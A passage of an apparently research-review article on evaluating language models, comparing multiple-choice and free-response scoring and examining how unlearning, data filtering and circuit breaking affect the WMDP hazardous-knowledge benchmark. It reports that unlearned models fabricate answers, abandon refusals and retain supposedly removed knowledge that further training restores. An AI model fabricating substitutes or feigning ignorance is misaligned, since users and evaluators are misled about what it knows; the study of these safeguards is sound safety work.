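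In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap on 670 calculation problems, which models answered either by picking from four options or by writing a program to compute the answer. Every model scored at least 20 points higher when picking, even when the researchers accepted computed answers within 20% of the right value.

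| Model | With options | After correction for guessing | Computed, within 20% | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.5% | 92.7% | 61.9% | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 88.5% | 84.7% | 55.7% | 29.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.1% | 84.1% | 45.8% | 38.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1% | 73.5% | 53.0% | 20.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 63.3% | 51.1% | 29.6% | 21.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 57.0% | 42.7% | 21.9% | 20.8 |

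Faulty answer keys explained part of the gap. The researchers found problems in 19 of the 67 question templates, and removing these narrowed the gap to 12–27 points. Models often made the same calculation error in both formats, but when given options, they then picked the nearest listed value and could still be marked correct. In the clearest cases, the model wrote that its own result was not among the options.

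Having to write a working program also put some models at a disadvantage. On a different set of problems, models that could code did about equally well with programs and with written calculations, so the coding requirement is unlikely to explain the gaps for the stronger models. For the weakest models, Ran and colleagues treat the measured gap as an upper limit on the true gap.

### Upper bound or different ability

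The news comparison is a reason to keep using multiple choice. If the scores are too high but the models stay in the same order, testers can still use a cheap, repeatable test to choose between them. Inflated scores can also be useful in safety tests, where underestimating a model is usually worse than overestimating it.

But models do not always rank in the same order on the two kinds of test. GPT-5.5 scored eight points below DeepSeek V4 Flash when it picked from options and seven points above it when it computed the answers. Chandak and colleagues also found several changes in rank among the 17 models they studied. The news study had less room for such changes because it covered only six models, some of them far apart in accuracy.

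The alternative view is that picking and producing are different abilities. In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) argue that multiple choice tests whether a model can validate answers, which is useful if its job is to compare or rank them. But they estimate that at most 7.2% of queries in one collection of ChatGPT conversations asked for an evaluation or comparison, while 79% of the tasks on the Open LLM Leaderboard were multiple choice.

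Two proposed replacements for standard multiple-choice questions draw on educational testing. In one, the model writes a short answer without seeing options. In the other, it picks an option and explains why, which can expose a lucky guess or earn partial credit for good reasoning. *Rethinking MCQ Benchmarks* tested a stricter version of the second format by requiring 21 models to justify choosing or rejecting each option. Scores fell by 10 to 45 points, though such results depend on how strictly the grader judges the explanations.

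Balepur and colleagues still recommend multiple choice for reading comprehension and for checking objective facts, with marking schemes that discourage guessing and stricter rules for writing questions. They also suggest pairing questions that have the same options but different right answers, because a model that ignores the question can't get both right.

Free response is the more relevant measure for a user-facing chatbot. In an unlearning test, though, multiple choice has the advantage of being easier, since a model that can't pick the right answer from a list seems unlikely to produce it without one.

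### When a model can state a fact but not pick it

That inference can fail because some models can write an answer but not choose its letter, as the colour test described earlier showed. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) reports that Llama also chose the wrong option after a valid calculation in about 9% of its multiple-choice outputs, for example because it converted a unit or decimal incorrectly. When the right choice was "Something else", some models kept recalculating to match a listed number. This happened in about 29% of Gemma's multiple-choice outputs and 14% of Llama's.

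The MATH comparison contains the same kind of error. When multiple-choice grading was wrong, it gave the model too much credit 85% of the time. The other 15% of the time it gave too little, because the model solved the problem without options but chose the wrong option when it had them. A multiple-choice total can therefore be higher than the free-response total and still miss some answers that the model can write.

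Ordinary models make this error on a minority of questions, so it rarely cancels out the help they get from the options. Unlearning might make it much more common on one subject. A tester can check this by removing the options from the questions and comparing the unlearned model's replies with the original model's.

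## What the WMDP questions measure and how they can be guessed

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on computer security and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote them at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked every question. Li and colleagues announced 4,157 questions in the first release, so some studies give a larger total.

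### Why the questions are proxies

Because a public test of how to make a weapon would help people make one, Li and colleagues asked about knowledge close to the hazardous kind. Some questions cover research that a person would have to understand before attempting something more dangerous. Others cover related topics, or a single component of a weapon. A cyberweapon, for example, needs a way to infect its target, a trigger and a payload, and a question can cover one of these without showing how to combine them.

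The WMDP team chose topics by mapping the stages of an attack. In biology, these run from planning through designing, building and testing an agent to releasing it. In computer security, they run from gathering information about a target to keeping control of it after a break-in. The chemistry questions cover buying materials, making and purifying a substance, moving it undetected and using it. The team mostly left out defensive knowledge, such as laboratory safety, because a model that lost it would be less useful to honest users. They also dropped every question that an expert flagged as sensitive and had outside lawyers check the benchmark against US export controls.

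*The WMDP Benchmark* uses multiple-choice questions because they can be scored automatically, other researchers can repeat the test, and the format was already a common way to test models' knowledge. The answer letter to which the model assigns the highest probability counts as its answer. The prompt includes no solved examples to raise the total probability the model assigns to the answer letters.

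Li and colleagues take a low score as a sign of missing knowledge, but they don't claim that a high score proves a model dangerous, because a model may know the facts but be unable to combine them into the steps of an attack. High scores are now common. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), the open models Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b each got about 86% of the biology questions right.

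The claim about low scores matters more for unlearning. In its favour, Li and colleagues report that their unlearning method also removed knowledge covered by a private set of more hazardous biology questions. But the claim includes no threshold for a low score. Researchers usually compare scores with the chance level of 25%. A model that had lost only its hazardous knowledge would score above chance if some questions were harmless, or if it could work out the answers from the options.

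### Harmless questions and the forget set

Some of the computer security questions are harmless. For *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, human raters read a random sample of 128 and judged that 20 tested ordinary computing knowledge. Perfect unlearning would leave that knowledge in place. The model in the study, Gemma 2 9B, originally scored 58% on the whole computer security set. If it kept that accuracy on the 20 harmless questions and guessed on the other 108, its score would be

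$$\frac{108 \times 0.25 + 20 \times 0.58}{128} \approx 30\%$$

If it got all 20 right, it would score about 37%. On this estimate, an unlearned model should score between 30% and 37%, and a score of 25% would mean it had lost some harmless knowledge too. The sample is small, so the true share of harmless questions could plausibly be from 10% to 23%.

The questions may also test knowledge that the forget set doesn't contain. For biology, Li and colleagues built the forget set from the research papers they had used to write the questions. For computer security, they searched GitHub for documents on the same topics and kept the most relevant passages. They didn't try to remove chemistry knowledge, because they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities.

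Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026), in *SHRED*, checked how well the forget sets match the questions. They searched the forget set for every word of seven or more letters in each correct answer, excluding very common words. At least one of these words appeared for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the computer security questions.

Even these figures are too high, because the same word can appear in an unrelated text. For instance, a question about an electric current would match an article on current affairs. Hu and colleagues read five of the computer security matches, and only one document contained anything relevant to the answer. They estimate that the forget set contains the answers to 10–15% of the computer security questions. But one fifth of 46.1% is about 9%, and five matches are far too few for a reliable estimate, so the true share could be below 1% or above 30%.

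Many computer security questions test a skill more than a fact. In the first release, 1,090 of the 2,225 were about assembly code, program functions or network packets. A model might answer such a question by reading code it had never seen, so deleting a set of documents wouldn't necessarily affect its answer.

Hu and colleagues' unlearning method, SHRED, targets the most informative words in the forget set. It lowered computer security accuracy by only about 3 to 5 points, which they attribute to the poor match. They suggest that methods with much larger effects disrupt the model's reasoning about the whole subject, including material that the forget set never covered. They still consider WMDP's computer security questions a useful test of general ability in the field.

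The incomplete match is partly deliberate. Li and colleagues withhold the test questions from the unlearning method because they want it to use a limited sample of documents to remove a whole area of knowledge. If it succeeds, accuracy should also fall on questions that the documents don't answer. But accuracy would fall in the same way if the method had instead damaged the model's ability to deal with the subject.

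### Picking the answer without the question

The biology questions match their forget set better, but many are easy to guess. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest option, which requires no knowledge of biology, gives a score of 46%.

They then gave three language models the options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B picked the right option 54.7% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. Llama 3.3's training data reportedly ends in December 2023, three months before WMDP came out, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

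All three models were right on the same 405 questions, 31.8% of the set. That number would have been about 20 if they had guessed at random, and about 179 if they had been just as accurate but their correct answers had been unrelated. They were probably responding to the same clues, although some questions may also have been easy for all three because the options helped them recall facts from training, which Balepur and colleagues found models doing on other tests.

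Models can also guess answers from clues alone on TOFU, another unlearning test. TOFU asks about authors who don't exist, so a model can't know the answers until it is trained on them. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* found that Gemma 2 9B scored over 63% on TOFU's multiple-choice questions without any such training. The paper's experiments left out the guessable questions.

O'Brien and colleagues set aside the 405 WMDP questions as shortcut questions and called the other 868 WMDP-Bio Robust. They compared the two groups using a model with 6.9 billion parameters that they had trained from scratch on unfiltered data. It got 297 of the shortcut questions right (73.33%) and 375 of the others (43.20%). Its score on the whole biology set was therefore

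$$\frac{405 \times 73.33\% + 868 \times 43.20\%}{1{,}273} = 52.79\%$$

The shortcut questions raised the model's score by almost ten points. After the correction for guessing, the model appears able to answer 37% of the full set but only 24% of the Robust set.

The Robust set still contains clues, because a question stayed in if even one of the three models got it wrong. Judging by the published figures, Llama 3.3 must have picked the right option on about 291 of the 868 questions (33.5%) without seeing the questions. The other two models scored about 29% and 27%. A model that took no part in the selection might find clues that these three missed.

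### Scoring each option separately

O'Brien and colleagues also made a version of the test for length-adjusted cloze scoring, in which the model can't compare the options. They used OpenAI's o3 model to identify 197 questions that depend on seeing all the options, and kept the other 1,076 as WMDP-Bio Verified Cloze.

At least 208 of the shortcut questions must still be in this set, since the researchers removed only 197 questions in total. But many of the shortcuts should no longer help.

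Scores fell sharply for every model they tested:

| Model | All biology questions | Shortcut | Robust | Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9B model, unfiltered data | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.0% | 79.5% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B Instruct | 63.9% | 85.7% | 53.7% | 38.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 86.7% | 58.3% | 42.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | 66.4% | 87.7% | 56.5% | 45.4% |
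| Tulu 3 8B | 69.6% | 87.2% | 61.4% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 89.1% | 64.6% | 46.3% |

The format also affects comparisons between models. Gemma 3 4B beat the researchers' own model by nine points on the Robust questions but did no better under cloze scoring. Llama 3.1 8B scored highest on the Robust questions, and Tulu 3 scored highest under cloze scoring.

Cloze scores have little room to fall when a model loses knowledge. The researchers' own model started only 11 points above chance, so even removing the knowledge completely would lower its score by about 11 points.

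### What models score when they never studied the subject

Researchers who test an unlearned model usually can't compare it with a model that never learned the material. O'Brien and colleagues came close to making such a model by filtering the training data. They used another language model to list 6,178 technical terms from papers in WMDP's biology forget set. Their strong filter removed any document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. In the final phase, which used more scientific text, their weak filter ran the flagged documents through a small classifier and restored those classified as harmless.

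They trained one model with each filter, using the same design and the same amount of text as for the unfiltered model.

| Training data | Shortcut questions | Robust questions | All biology questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 73.3% | 43.2% | 52.8% |
| Weak filter | 56.8% | 33.9% | 41.2% |
| Strong filter | 49.1% | 34.7% | 39.3% |

(The total for the strong filter is calculated from the other two columns; the paper prints 39.9%.)

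The filtered models still got about 40% of the questions right, and about half of the shortcut questions. Unlearning lowered the score of a similar-sized model trained on the subject to 29.3%. The comparison is rough, because the models differ and the filters probably missed some relevant text, but it suggests that unlearning damaged more than the model's knowledge. If unlearning had removed only the facts, the model should still have been able to use the clues in the options.

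The filters also lowered scores on the shortcut questions by 17 to 24 points. The unfiltered model had therefore answered some of them from knowledge, so dropping these questions from the test removes some evidence of knowledge as well as guesses.

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the filtered model scored lower because it was less used to multiple-choice questions. They gave the unfiltered and weak-filter models extra training on 98,764 multiple-choice examples, after removing any that contained terms from the list. Both models improved by about two points on the Robust questions, and the gap between them stayed at almost ten points. Lack of practice with the format is therefore unlikely to explain the filtered model's lower score.

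Scores can also rise when a model has learned no true facts about the subject. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the papers in the forget set with false information, and added the results to the training data. They expected this to lower scores further, but it often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the false text made the models familiar enough with the language of biology to use clues in the answer options.

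### Filtering compared with circuit breaking

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to produce scrambled internal activations on hazardous text and its usual activations on harmless text. They tested circuit breaking alone and with extra training against attacks on the model's internal activations.

Which safeguard did better depended on the test format. On the Robust multiple-choice questions, the circuit-breaking models scored lower than the filtered ones, which counts as better protection. Under cloze scoring, the filtered models scored lower, at chance. The differences were small, but a developer who used only one format might have chosen a different safeguard than with the other.

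Another of their experiments suggests a reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers in the forget set, and each model answered them with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models did well. Models with circuit breaking tended to get the questions wrong even though the abstract contained the answer, which is much like failing the colour test, but only on hazardous topics.

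The circuit-breaking models' scores on the biology questions quickly recovered when the researchers trained the models on WikiText, a collection of general Wikipedia articles. The articles were not about hazardous biology, so the models had most likely kept the knowledge. The same training did not raise the filtered models' scores. Even after 10,000 steps of training on papers from the forget set, the filtered models resisted relearning the knowledge better than the circuit-breaking models did.

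Li and colleagues' claim about low scores therefore did not hold for circuit breaking. The circuit-broken models had the lowest multiple-choice scores, but they still contained the dangerous knowledge, and more of it than the filtered models did.

Circuit breaking may still be useful as a safeguard, because it makes it harder for a filtered model to use hazardous information that it finds with a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues got their best overall results by combining filtering with circuit breaking, although no combination held up when an attacker both trained the model further and gave it the relevant text.

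The effects of filtering may not last as well in other kinds of model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that they could be reversed relatively easily in models trained on protein sequences. That study measured predictions about proteins, so it doesn't show how such models would do on a test like WMDP.

### Filtered models that write their answers

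O'Brien and colleagues did not grade written answers to the WMDP questions. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used both multiple-choice and free-response questions, with medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They compared removing whole medical documents from the training data with keeping the documents but stopping the model from learning to predict the medical words in them.

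The models trained for the study had up to 1.8 billion parameters, and the largest were tested on questions from Indian and US medical exams. Both kinds of filtering lowered multiple-choice scores to around chance, with no noticeable loss on other subjects. Cloze scoring gave similar results. A tester with only the exam scores might have concluded that the two methods worked equally well.

Filtering clearly affected the written answers. The researchers trained the models to chat, asked them health questions that people commonly search for, and had Claude Sonnet 4 grade the replies. With word-level filtering, replies were correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's, and were much less coherent and relevant. Removing whole documents had a milder effect. Neither method did much harm on everyday requests unrelated to medicine.

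The two methods also differed on a third measure, how well the models predicted medical text. The model trained without medical documents did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing power. The model trained with the stronger version of word-level filtering, which also hid the medical words from the model, did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computing power.

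The exams may have been too hard to reveal what the document-filtered model still knew. A model with a little everyday medical knowledge could give a partly correct reply about a common symptom and still have to guess on a licensing exam. The free-response test also used different questions and differently trained versions of the models, so the format can't explain the whole contrast. Asking the same questions with and without answer options would give a closer comparison.

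## What unlearned models write when their multiple-choice score falls

Unlearning raises the same difficulty as filtering, because a score near 25% doesn't tell a tester what the model would write. Suppose a developer tries to remove the fact that Mercury is the closest planet to the Sun. Letter scoring now returns A (Venus) instead of C (Mercury), which looks like success. If a user asked the same question, the model might give any of these replies:

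| Reply | Outcome |
|---|---|
| "Venus is the closest planet to the Sun." | Fluent wrong answer |
| "##ven##ven##ven##ven" | Nonsense |
| "I don't have any information about that." | Refusal |
| "Mercury is the closest planet to the Sun." | The right fact, stated anyway |

A model can give any of these four replies alongside the same wrong letter, and a model that always gave the same one of the four could score about 25%. The first reply would mislead a user, and the second might mean the model no longer works properly. The third leaves it unclear whether the model has lost the knowledge or is withholding it. The fourth means the unlearning failed. How often each occurs depends largely on the training method.

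### The unlearning objective

Fan and colleagues write the goal of unlearning as

$$\min_\theta \; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $D_f$ for the forget set and $D_r$ for the retain set. The forget loss $\ell_f$ and the retain loss $\ell_r$ are the two penalties described earlier, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The retain loss is often ordinary next-token prediction on harmless text, or a penalty for departing from the original model's outputs.

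Most unlearning methods differ mainly in the forget loss, and Fan and colleagues use it to sort them into three families. One pushes the model's outputs away from the original model's, another scrambles its internal representations, and the third trains the model to refuse. None of these losses targets the option letters, so any change in the letter scores is a side effect.

### Pushing the outputs away

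The simplest method in the first family is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by making the texts in the forget set less probable. It increases $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the text. This quantity has no upper limit, so the training has no natural stopping point. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, point out that the model can lower a token's probability either by reducing that token's logit or by raising the logits of unrelated tokens. Raising unrelated logits can fill the model's replies with rubbish.

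Negative preference optimization (NPO) adds a brake. Its forget loss is

$$\ell_{\text{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained gives text $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the original model gave it. The ratio $r$ starts at 1 and falls during training. The derivative of the loss with respect to $\log \pi_\theta$ is $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, which measures how strongly training pushes down the probability of $y$. It starts at 1 and shrinks as $r$ falls, whereas under gradient ascent it would stay at 1.

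NPO reduces the weight on the gradient as $r$ falls, by an amount that depends on $\beta$. Suppose training has halved the probability of every token in a 100-token passage, so that $r = 2^{-100}$. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the weight has dropped to about 0.2% of its original value. If $\beta$ is 0.01, two thirds of it remains, so training may still do a lot of damage. Fan and colleagues tuned $\beta$ within this range. Gu and colleagues mistakenly argue that NPO's loss is unbounded, like that of gradient ascent, but it approaches zero as $r$ falls.

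Fan and colleagues examined Llama 3 8B Instruct after unlearning with NPO and found that the logits of A, B, C and D had all dropped to similarly low values. The model's wrong answer was therefore just the letter with the highest of four low logits. Other tokens had far higher logits and produced malformed text, such as one fragment repeated over and over. Gu and colleagues looked at the probabilities for the first token over the whole vocabulary and found them concentrated on a few tokens, often rare or irrelevant ones.

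The four letters thus have nearly equal scores, while most of the probability across the vocabulary is concentrated on one or a few other tokens. If a tester rescales the four letters' scores to add up to 1, the model looks undecided among them, although it is almost certain to write something else.

### Scrambling internal representations

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) is the method that Li and colleagues introduced along with WMDP. It works on the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, give its full loss as

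$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\left\|h_\theta(x) - c\,u\right\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r}\left\|h_\theta(x) - h_{\text{ref}}(x)\right\|^2$$

where $h_\theta(x)$ is the hidden state at a chosen layer and $h_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the original model's. The vector $u$ is a random direction, fixed before training, and $c$ sets its length. The first term pulls the hidden state on hazardous text towards this meaningless target. The second, weighted by $\alpha$, keeps the hidden state on harmless text where it was. Circuit breaking, which O'Brien and colleagues compared with data filtering, belongs to the same family.

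To see what this does to the output, Dang and colleagues assume that the training works almost perfectly. On any hazardous text the hidden state is then $c\,u + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small random error. If $g$ stands for the layers above and $W$ for the final step that turns a hidden state into logits, the logits are approximately

$$z \approx W g(c\,u) + W\,\nabla g(c\,u)^{\top}\epsilon$$

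The first term is the same for every hazardous prompt, and the second is noise, so the next token and the model's ranking of the answer letters are almost unrelated to the question. Accuracy would be 25% on a four-option test whose correct answers are spread evenly across the letters. Dang and colleagues expect a model with such random logits to have low confidence and give wrong or nonsensical replies.

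Real models don't reach this limit. In Fan and colleagues' comparison, RMU left the overall pattern of logits closer to the original model's than NPO did, but it changed which letter had the highest logit. The replies vary too. One reply shown by Fan and colleagues is a string of ordinary words with no clear meaning. When Gu and colleagues asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its risks to the heart, the RMU model made up a description and the NPO model repeated odd tokens.

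### Training refusals

The third family trains the model to decline. The "I don't know" (IDK) method pairs each prompt $x$ from the forget set with a refusal $y$ from a prepared collection, $D_{\text{IDK}}$, and makes that refusal more probable:

$$\ell_{\text{IDK}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f,\; y\in D_{\text{IDK}}}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead trains the model to prefer a refusal to its normal reply. IDK+AP combines refusal training with a second loss that preserves normal answers on the retain set. Fan and colleagues also place ELM in this family. ELM trains the model to respond as the original model would if told to write as a novice.

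Refusal training can leave a model's ranking of the answer letters almost unchanged. In the planet example, the token "I" had a probability of 0.12. If training raised that to 0.95 and reduced the probability of every other token in proportion, C would still be more probable than A, B or D. Users would mostly receive refusals, but the model would still get the question right under letter scoring.

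Gu and colleagues found something similar when they trained a model with IDK+AP. Its accuracy on WMDP's biology questions went from 71.1% to 70.7%, while the share of written questions it refused rose from 5.9% to 15.0%. (They call this model Llama 3 8B in the results table but Qwen3 8B in the text introducing it.) A model that refuses written questions usually scores near 25% on multiple choice only when something else has also disturbed its choice of letters. When the researchers applied RMU and then IDK+AP to Zephyr 7B, the model scored low on the multiple-choice test and refused 63.4% of the written questions.

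### Twelve methods on one model

Fan and colleagues applied twelve methods to Llama 3 8B Instruct, using plain text about biosecurity as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set. They ran each method for only 125 training steps of four samples each. For the methods that need questions and answers, they used GPT-4o to convert the plain text into that form.

They measured multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP and an entailment score based on the text the model wrote. For the entailment score, a separate language model read each reply and the reference answer, and decided whether the reply implied the reference, contradicted it or did neither. The score is the share of replies that implied the reference, so successful unlearning should lower it. Two worked examples at the start of the prompt showed the model being tested how to answer briefly, so that it would not lose marks merely for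 its format.

| Method | Approach | Entailment score | GPT-4o mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| GradDiff | Push outputs away | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| NPO | Push outputs away | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| SimNPO | Push outputs away | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NPO+SAM | Push outputs away | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NPO+IRM | Push outputs away | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| RMU | Scramble representations | 0.16 | 0.12 |
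| RR (circuit breaking) | Scramble representations | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| RMU+LAT | Scramble representations | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| TAR | Scramble representations | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ELM | Train refusals | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| DPO | Train refusals | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| IDK+AP | Train refusals | 0.07 | 0.08 |

(GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with normal training on the retain set, and SimNPO is NPO without the original model's probabilities. SAM, IRM, LAT and TAR all involve extra training meant to make the unlearning harder to undo.)

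The NPO and RMU models had almost the same multiple-choice accuracy, 28% and 27%, but the RMU model wrote a reply containing the right answer on about one question in six, compared with one in fifty for the NPO model. A larger entailment model gave nearly the same scores as the first, and GPT-4o mini showed the same broad pattern, so the gap doesn't depend on the choice of judge.

A low entailment score is also ambiguous, because a fluent wrong answer, nonsense and a refusal all count as zero. The malformed replies suggest that the NPO model had trouble writing anything at all, so its score of 0.02 may not be the better result it appears to be.

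Scores above zero may also not show that a model still knows the facts, because the prompt may still have listed the answer options. In the sample that Fan and colleagues show, the original model's reply begins with an option letter and repeats that option's wording. The original model's entailment score of 0.70 is also close to the multiple-choice accuracy of 71.1% that Gu and colleagues report, whereas scores usually fall when models have to answer without options. If the prompt did list the options, a model that copied one at random would score about 0.25, so RMU's 0.16 would not prove that the model still knew any of the facts, although users would still see some right answers.

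Multiple choice puts the refusal methods in the worst light. Their accuracy on WMDP stayed higher than that of the other families, and Fan and colleagues give this as a main reason why few researchers use them. The written replies tell a more mixed story. ELM left the most right answers of any method, but IDK+AP left fewer than RMU did. (Fan and colleagues' discussion calls DPO the best of the three on this measure, which doesn't match their table.)

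On a larger model, Qwen2.5 14B, NPO and RMU ranked in opposite orders on the two measures. RMU had lower multiple-choice accuracy than NPO (32% against 36%) but a higher entailment score (0.34 against 0.28).

Still, all twelve methods also made correct answers rarer in the models' writing. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) reports a similar result outside WMDP. After unlearning with GradDiff's combination of losses, an OLMo model gave lower probability to the target answers to 50 open questions in computer science. The average negative log-likelihood, which rises as an answer becomes less probable, went from 1.39 to 2.59. The test was small, covered only one model and one method, and doesn't show what the model would have written instead.

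### Counting the replies that were letters

Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, counted how often unlearned versions of Zephyr 7B actually replied with a letter. They accepted a reply to a WMDP biology question only if its next token was exactly A, B, C or D. After RMU, about 40% of the replies qualified, and about 40% of those were correct. The researchers credited each of the other replies with 25%, as if the model had guessed, so the total was about

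$$0.40 \times 0.40 + 0.60 \times 0.25 = 0.31$$

The original model had scored 66.5%, and the unlearned model's total was 31%. The unlearned model gave no letter on most questions but did clearly better than guessing when it gave one, so the low total does not show that it was guessing on nearly every question. If the researchers had marked the unreadable replies wrong, the total would have been 16%.

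However, the correct letters are evidence of only a little surviving knowledge. Correcting for guessing reduces the 40% to 20%, which is 8% of all the questions. Some of those may have been shortcut questions, which a model can answer from the options alone.

ELM's total score was about the same, but for a different reason. Roughly 90% of its replies were answer letters, and its accuracy was around 30%, so its low score had little to do with format.

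Jang and colleagues also compared these results with letter scoring and found that the two sets of accuracies were closely correlated. They conclude that refusals and wrongly formatted answers were probably not masking knowledge that the unlearned models still had.

Part of this agreement is automatic, because when the most probable token is a letter, letter scoring picks the same letter. This applies to about nine in ten ELM replies. The 60% of RMU replies that were not letters are better evidence. If letter scoring also gave a total of about 31%, the top letter must have been right on only a quarter of those questions, the rate expected from guessing. Letter scoring would then have revealed no knowledge beyond what the replies showed. But a test of one token can't show what a longer reply would contain.

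### Damage that MMLU misses

To see whether MMLU gives a fair picture of a model's general ability after unlearning, Fan and colleagues added two tests that require written answers. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions. On Llama 3 8B, MMLU did pick up some of the damage from NPO, with a score of 46% against RMU's 60%. On Qwen2.5 14B it picked up very little:

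| Test | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 72% | 76% |
| MathQA (multiple choice) | 51% | 53% |
| GSM8K (written) | 0% | 90% |
| IFEval (written) | 14% | 45% |

A developer who saw only the first two rows might have chosen either method. The NPO model couldn't solve any mathematics problems in writing, yet it wrote the right answer to 28% of the WMDP questions. Unlearning had apparently harmed its long replies more than the short ones it was supposed to prevent. The comparison doesn't include the original model, so it can't show how much RMU itself had harmed the model.

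Models trained to refuse with DPO scored no better on MMLU than models unlearned with methods such as NPO, so DPO gained a reputation for being just as damaging. But on GSM8K and IFEval, the DPO models stayed close to the original model. IDK+AP, another form of refusal training, did more harm. Fan and colleagues suspect this is because it forces up the probability of a fixed refusal instead of teaching a preference. A short round of DPO before IDK+AP reduced the harm.

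Gu and colleagues found even larger gaps on Zephyr 7B. Besides scoring each model on MMLU, they counted how many general-knowledge questions it answered correctly in writing and how often it followed instructions.

| Model | MMLU | Correct written answers | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.5% | 1,591 | 99.0% |
| RMU | 57.5% | 1,597 | 98.4% |
| IDK+AP | 57.5% | 1,502 | 26.6% |
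| SimNPO | 49.5% | 1,332 | 95.4% |
| NPO | 43.7% | 53 | 0% |

After correction for guessing, NPO's MMLU score implies that the model could still answer about 25% of the questions, more than half of the 45% it could answer before. But it had lost 97% of its correct written answers. On the second model, SimNPO lowered MMLU from 63.8% to 55.8%, while the number of correct written answers fell from 1,720 to 39. After IDK+AP, the second model followed all instructions, whereas the first had followed them poorly.

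RMU does well on these tests, but they mostly cover subjects far from the forget set. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) tested subjects closer to it. They had a language model write harmless questions around keywords from the forget set, so that a text about mixing dangerous chemicals might lead to a question about mixing ingredients in cooking. They tested four unlearning methods, including RMU and a version of NPO. The original models could answer the questions, but the unlearned models' replies to 75.2% of them got the lowest mark on a ten-point scale, usually because the replies were incomplete or gibberish.

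The researchers then trained another model to search for harmless questions on unrelated subjects that would make an unlearned model fail. On the questions it found, 98.7% of the replies got the lowest mark. A search can therefore find such failures, but this figure doesn't measure how often ordinary users would see them, because the search selected questions that had made the model fail.

Hazardous text earlier in a conversation can also disturb an RMU model's answers to harmless questions. *RA$^2$* (2026) measured how much the wording of an unlearned model's replies overlapped with the original model's. When WMDP text came before an MMLU question, RMU's overlap was 28.0 out of 100, compared with 49.2 on the study's other set of MMLU questions. The paper's new method reached 43.7 with the WMDP text. Models unlearned with gradient ascent or GradDiff produced degenerate text on both sets.

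### Refusals that don't last

A clear refusal is better for users than an invented answer. Gu and colleagues therefore call an unlearned model dishonest if it confidently restates the forgotten knowledge, makes up a substitute, or says it doesn't know and then changes its position. This definition doesn't require intent to deceive, despite the paper's title.

They asked about 1,200 WMDP biology questions without the answer options and used a pattern-matching rule to detect refusals. The rule agreed fairly well with GPT-4.1 mini on a sample of 4,000 replies. After each refusal, they asked the model whether it was really sure it didn't know, and counted the refusal as stable if the model said yes or declined again. This check is weak because a model that tends to say yes would pass it.

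| Version of Zephyr 7B | Refused at first | Refused and kept to it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| RMU, then IDK+AP | 63.4% | 26.2% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |

RMU did not make the model more likely to admit ignorance. Instructing models to refuse when unsure made little difference with RMU or with the methods based on gradient ascent. Nearly all of the RMU model's replies on the forgotten subject were therefore attempts at an answer, or text that looked like one. Adding IDK+AP produced many refusals, but the model abandoned most of them after one mild question.

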